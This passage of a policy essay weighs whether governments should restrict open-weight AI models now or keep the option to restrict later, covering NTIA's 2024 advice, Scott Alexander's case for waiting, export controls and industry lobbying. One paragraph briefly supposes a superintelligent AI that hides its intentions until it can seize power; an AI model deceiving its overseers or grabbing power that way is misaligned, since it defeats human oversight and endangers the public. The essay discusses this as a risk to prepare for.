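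The lack of an end date is a warning sign but not proof. OpenAI gave no end date when it postponed gpt-oss, but published the weights 25 days later. It is more worrying if a review date passes without a written decision, if the developer answers one question and then adds another it could have asked at the start, if the planned tests have no staff or budget, or if nobody has checked the latest open models.

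If a developer first cited a specific danger as its reason for withholding the weights and now cites its customers or competitors, it has probably decided to keep them private permanently. That may be the right decision, but the developer should then defend it as a permanent restriction, because it can no longer justify withholding the weights by the value of learning more.

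## Restricting now or keeping the option to restrict later

Option value can also be an argument for openness. A government that leaves open-weight releases alone this year can still ban them next year, and by then it will have seen what people do with the models. If it bans them now, it may never find out. An unsure government can therefore have the same reason to delay legislating that an unsure developer has to delay publishing.

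### The 2024 advice to monitor first

The American government took this position in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA wrote the report in response to an order President Biden signed in October 2023, and collected 332 public comments. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

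NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and build its ability to respond, which its *Recommendations* describe as preserving "the option to restrict" some future models. A ban in 2024 would have made it harder for researchers and regulators to gather the evidence they needed.

For each danger, officials would choose early signs to watch for, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses if a model crossed it. One early sign is what the best closed models can do, since open models usually gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this replication lag the "policymaking runway".

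NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, although restrictions work best before a capability is public.

The time available to act is short for a government. Recent estimates for hacking skills are about four to seven months, but NTIA took nine months from the president's order just to publish its advice.

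### American policy since 2024

Later policy has mostly not restricted open weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited exports of the most capable closed models' weights but exempted open ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that officials had been debating a ban a year earlier. He suggested that the government now opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

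In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes as part of a plan to strengthen cybersecurity. On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies how the review would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open models would not have to take part. According to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the exemption covers models from American companies, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Sources quoted in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said open models might still face review later if their capabilities jumped.

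A reasonable argument for this exemption is that if closed models reach dangerous capabilities first, testing them gives the government notice of what open models will soon be able to do. But this fails when an open model has an unusual skill or catches up suddenly, as GLM-5.3 did. A review that begins after such a jump may come after the weights are public. The government still learns something from CAISI's tests of Chinese open models, but the exemption removes a source of evidence that NTIA's strategy depends on.

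A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should cover open-weight models and that the government must be able to ban any model that fails. Without that power, reviewers can discover a danger but not prevent the release.

### Alexander's argument for waiting

In August 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people who worry about AI should wait rather than campaign now for a ban on open weights. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but his reason for waiting is political. He believes the public hates preparing for disasters and then reacts strongly, sometimes too strongly, once one happens. His examples are the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face incident.

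Alexander expects a campaign for an early ban to use up all of the AI safety movement's political influence and still fail, because supporters of open weights are powerful and sincerely believe they are right. He would accept losing that influence only if waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a "foreshock", would be too late.

Alexander thinks hacking does not meet this condition. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet became unusable. Defenders might also cope well, in which case a ban would have been a mistake. He takes that possibility seriously because open weights let people own their AI instead of renting it from a company that sets the rules.

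Biological attacks worry him more, but he points out that most people who attempt them are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill few people, and governments would react at once.

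Alexander makes an exception for superintelligent AI that tries to seize power. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, and research to prevent this could take years, so people cannot wait for a warning. He still does not think this requires banning open weights now. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if their developers had made them safe, those closed models could help people prepare for dangerous open models.

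### Whether a warning would come in time

The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between AI making attacks twice as effective and a thousand times as effective.

Suppose attempts happen at a constant rate of a per year and this period lasts T years. The chance of at least one attempt during it is

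1 − e^(−aT).

If there is one attempt every five years on average and the period lasts one year, the chance of at least one attempt during the period is only 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the period could pass without warning about four times out of five.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it doubles their frequency, the chance of a warning rises to 33%. But if the government takes six months to pass a ban, only an attempt in the first half of the year would help, which brings the chance back down to 18%.

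He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough to act. Cyberattacks are so common that such a warning is much more likely. However, a law passed after a wave of hacking might restrict only models' hacking skills. A developer could comply by removing hacking data from a model's training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and still publish the model with dangerous biological knowledge.

Some warnings of misuse come before anyone is hurt. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic can see such requests because it hosts Claude, but the developer of a downloaded model could not see them. A government that relies on warnings therefore gets fewer early ones from open models and has to depend more on actual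 attacks.

### How much a later ban could still prevent

Even a clear warning is useful only if there is still harm to prevent. A later ban can stop new releases but cannot recall models that are already public, so each release can reduce the value of the option to restrict.

The numbers from the worked example show how much this matters. This time the gain of 100 or the loss of 300 builds up over several releases, and the government bans new ones as soon as it sees serious harm. Let s be the share of the total loss that the models already public will cause despite the ban. Leaving out discounting, allowing releases is worth

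0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300s = 80 − 60s.

| When the warning comes | s | Value of allowing releases |
|---|---|---|
| After the first of four equally harmful releases | 0.25 | 65 |
| After the third | 0.75 | 35 |
| After one release that makes all the harm possible | 1 | 20 |

The alternative is to ban releases for six months while testers study the models privately. If the testers have an even chance of learning the truth, the ban is worth 42.5, and allowing releases is better if the warning comes before about 62% of the harm can no longer be prevented. If the tests are certain to reveal the truth, the ban is worth 68, and allowing releases is better only if the warning comes before 20% of the harm can no longer be prevented.

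So Alexander's strategy works best when harm grows gradually and people can repair it. After a ban, the best public model would stop improving while closed models kept improving. Defenders could use the closed models to find and fix the flaws that the old public model can exploit, so s would be small for much of the damage from hacking. It would also be small for a model that is soon outclassed, provided that defences improve too.

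Keeping the option to restrict later works worst when no smaller harms come before a severe one. If one release gives many people the ability to start a pandemic, s is close to 1 and the option to ban later models does almost nothing to reduce that danger. The released model stays dangerous after newer models come out, because a pathogen design still works after better designs exist.

A ban in one country also leaves foreign developers free to publish. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. Since the best open models are Chinese, the Chinese government holds much of the option to restrict. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that it was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Foreign releases weaken a ban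 whether it starts today or next year, so they do not settle when to restrict.

### What the law can reach after publication

A government that acts too late to stop a release still has some power over how people use the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places that many users have to go through.

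Model weights themselves are hard to control. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. According to a July 2026 article on Tech Policy Press, open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that passes copies directly between users and so has no central operator that a court could order to stop.

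Governments have more influence over the businesses and goods around a model:

- **Download platforms.** NTIA suggests that the government could require them to remove restricted weights, which would stop people who do not know where else to look.
- **Hosting companies.** Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. A government could forbid them to offer a particular model or require them to check who is using it.
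- **Computing hardware.** Large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A model like Kimi K3, which needs at least eight advanced chips, is therefore easier to police than one that runs on a laptop.
- **Dangerous materials.** If a model helps people make a weapon, the government can control the ingredients.

These measures make a dangerous model harder to use but do not stop anyone who has the files and the hardware from running it. They are most useful against opportunistic misusers. They would also cut off volunteer defenders who rent the same model because they cannot afford to run it themselves.

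This legal power also weakens over time, because a later model with the same capability may run on a single cheap machine, where controls on hosting companies and data centres have no effect.

### Whether restrictions are reversible

The case for restricting first depends on a government being able to lift the restriction if it proves unnecessary. The American government quickly reversed one such restriction in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) also presents the reversal as evidence that a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable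 models are available elsewhere.

The shutdown lasted 18 days, but some of its effects may last much longer. A Lawfare commentary argues that the lost trust will be hard to repair. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the episode helped Chinese developers of open models and showed that the American government had a "kill switch". R Street generally opposes heavy regulation. Neither commentary measures how many customers left permanently.

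A ban on open weights could be harder to reverse than an order restricting hosted models. Anthropic could switch its service back on, but an open project that has lost its funding and staff may never restart. NTIA lists losing talent and investment to other countries as a drawback of restriction, though it expects targeted rules to do less damage than broad ones. A ban would also bring more customers to companies that sell hosted access, giving those companies a reason to defend the ban after the danger had passed.

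But openness also creates vested interests, because every year without restrictions, more companies build products on open weights and have more to lose from a ban. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore face stronger opposition when it decides to act. Alexander expects that a disaster would overcome that opposition, but smaller harms that accumulate slowly might not.

### The industry's case against early restriction

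The July 2026 industry letter, coordinated by Microsoft, shows how large this coalition has become. It began with 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban, and he thinks concern about a ban is reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown.

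The signatories base their case partly on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let small businesses and public institutions adapt advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. The resulting competition, they say, lowers prices for chips, cloud services and applications as well as for models, and customers keep control of their data and the improvements they make. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (Fortune, 2026).

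The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad, and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". They also want more computing power for start-ups and public investment in shared data and evaluation tools. Many of them would profit from these policies, but the benefits to users are real, and users would start losing them as soon as a ban took effect.

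Waiting for demonstrated harm is a good rule when the first harm is small and most of the danger can still be prevented afterward. The letter's signatories do not explain what a government should do when the first demonstration could be a catastrophe, and they name no capability too dangerous to publish. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter does not address this. Anthropic's statement supported only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

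### Making the option usable

An option to restrict later is worth little if the government lacks the legal power to use it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an American agency would need authority from Congress and would have to act fast. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably does not protect model weights, but they would still class a rule against releasing weights as a prior restraint, meaning a government ban imposed before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of these bans. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

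The June order took effect within a day, but its legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the underlying technology. If a government relies on improvised powers in an emergency, a court may block them.

Congress could instead pass a law now that takes effect only if tests show a specified danger. Open projects could continue in the meantime, and legislators would not have to design the rules in a panic. Supporters of open weights might fight this law too, so it could still do the political damage that worries Alexander. Congress would also have to choose the right trigger. If the trigger were an open model reaching the dangerous capability, the restrictions would come too late for that model. If it were a closed model's test results, the restrictions could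 be in force months before most developers of open models caught up.
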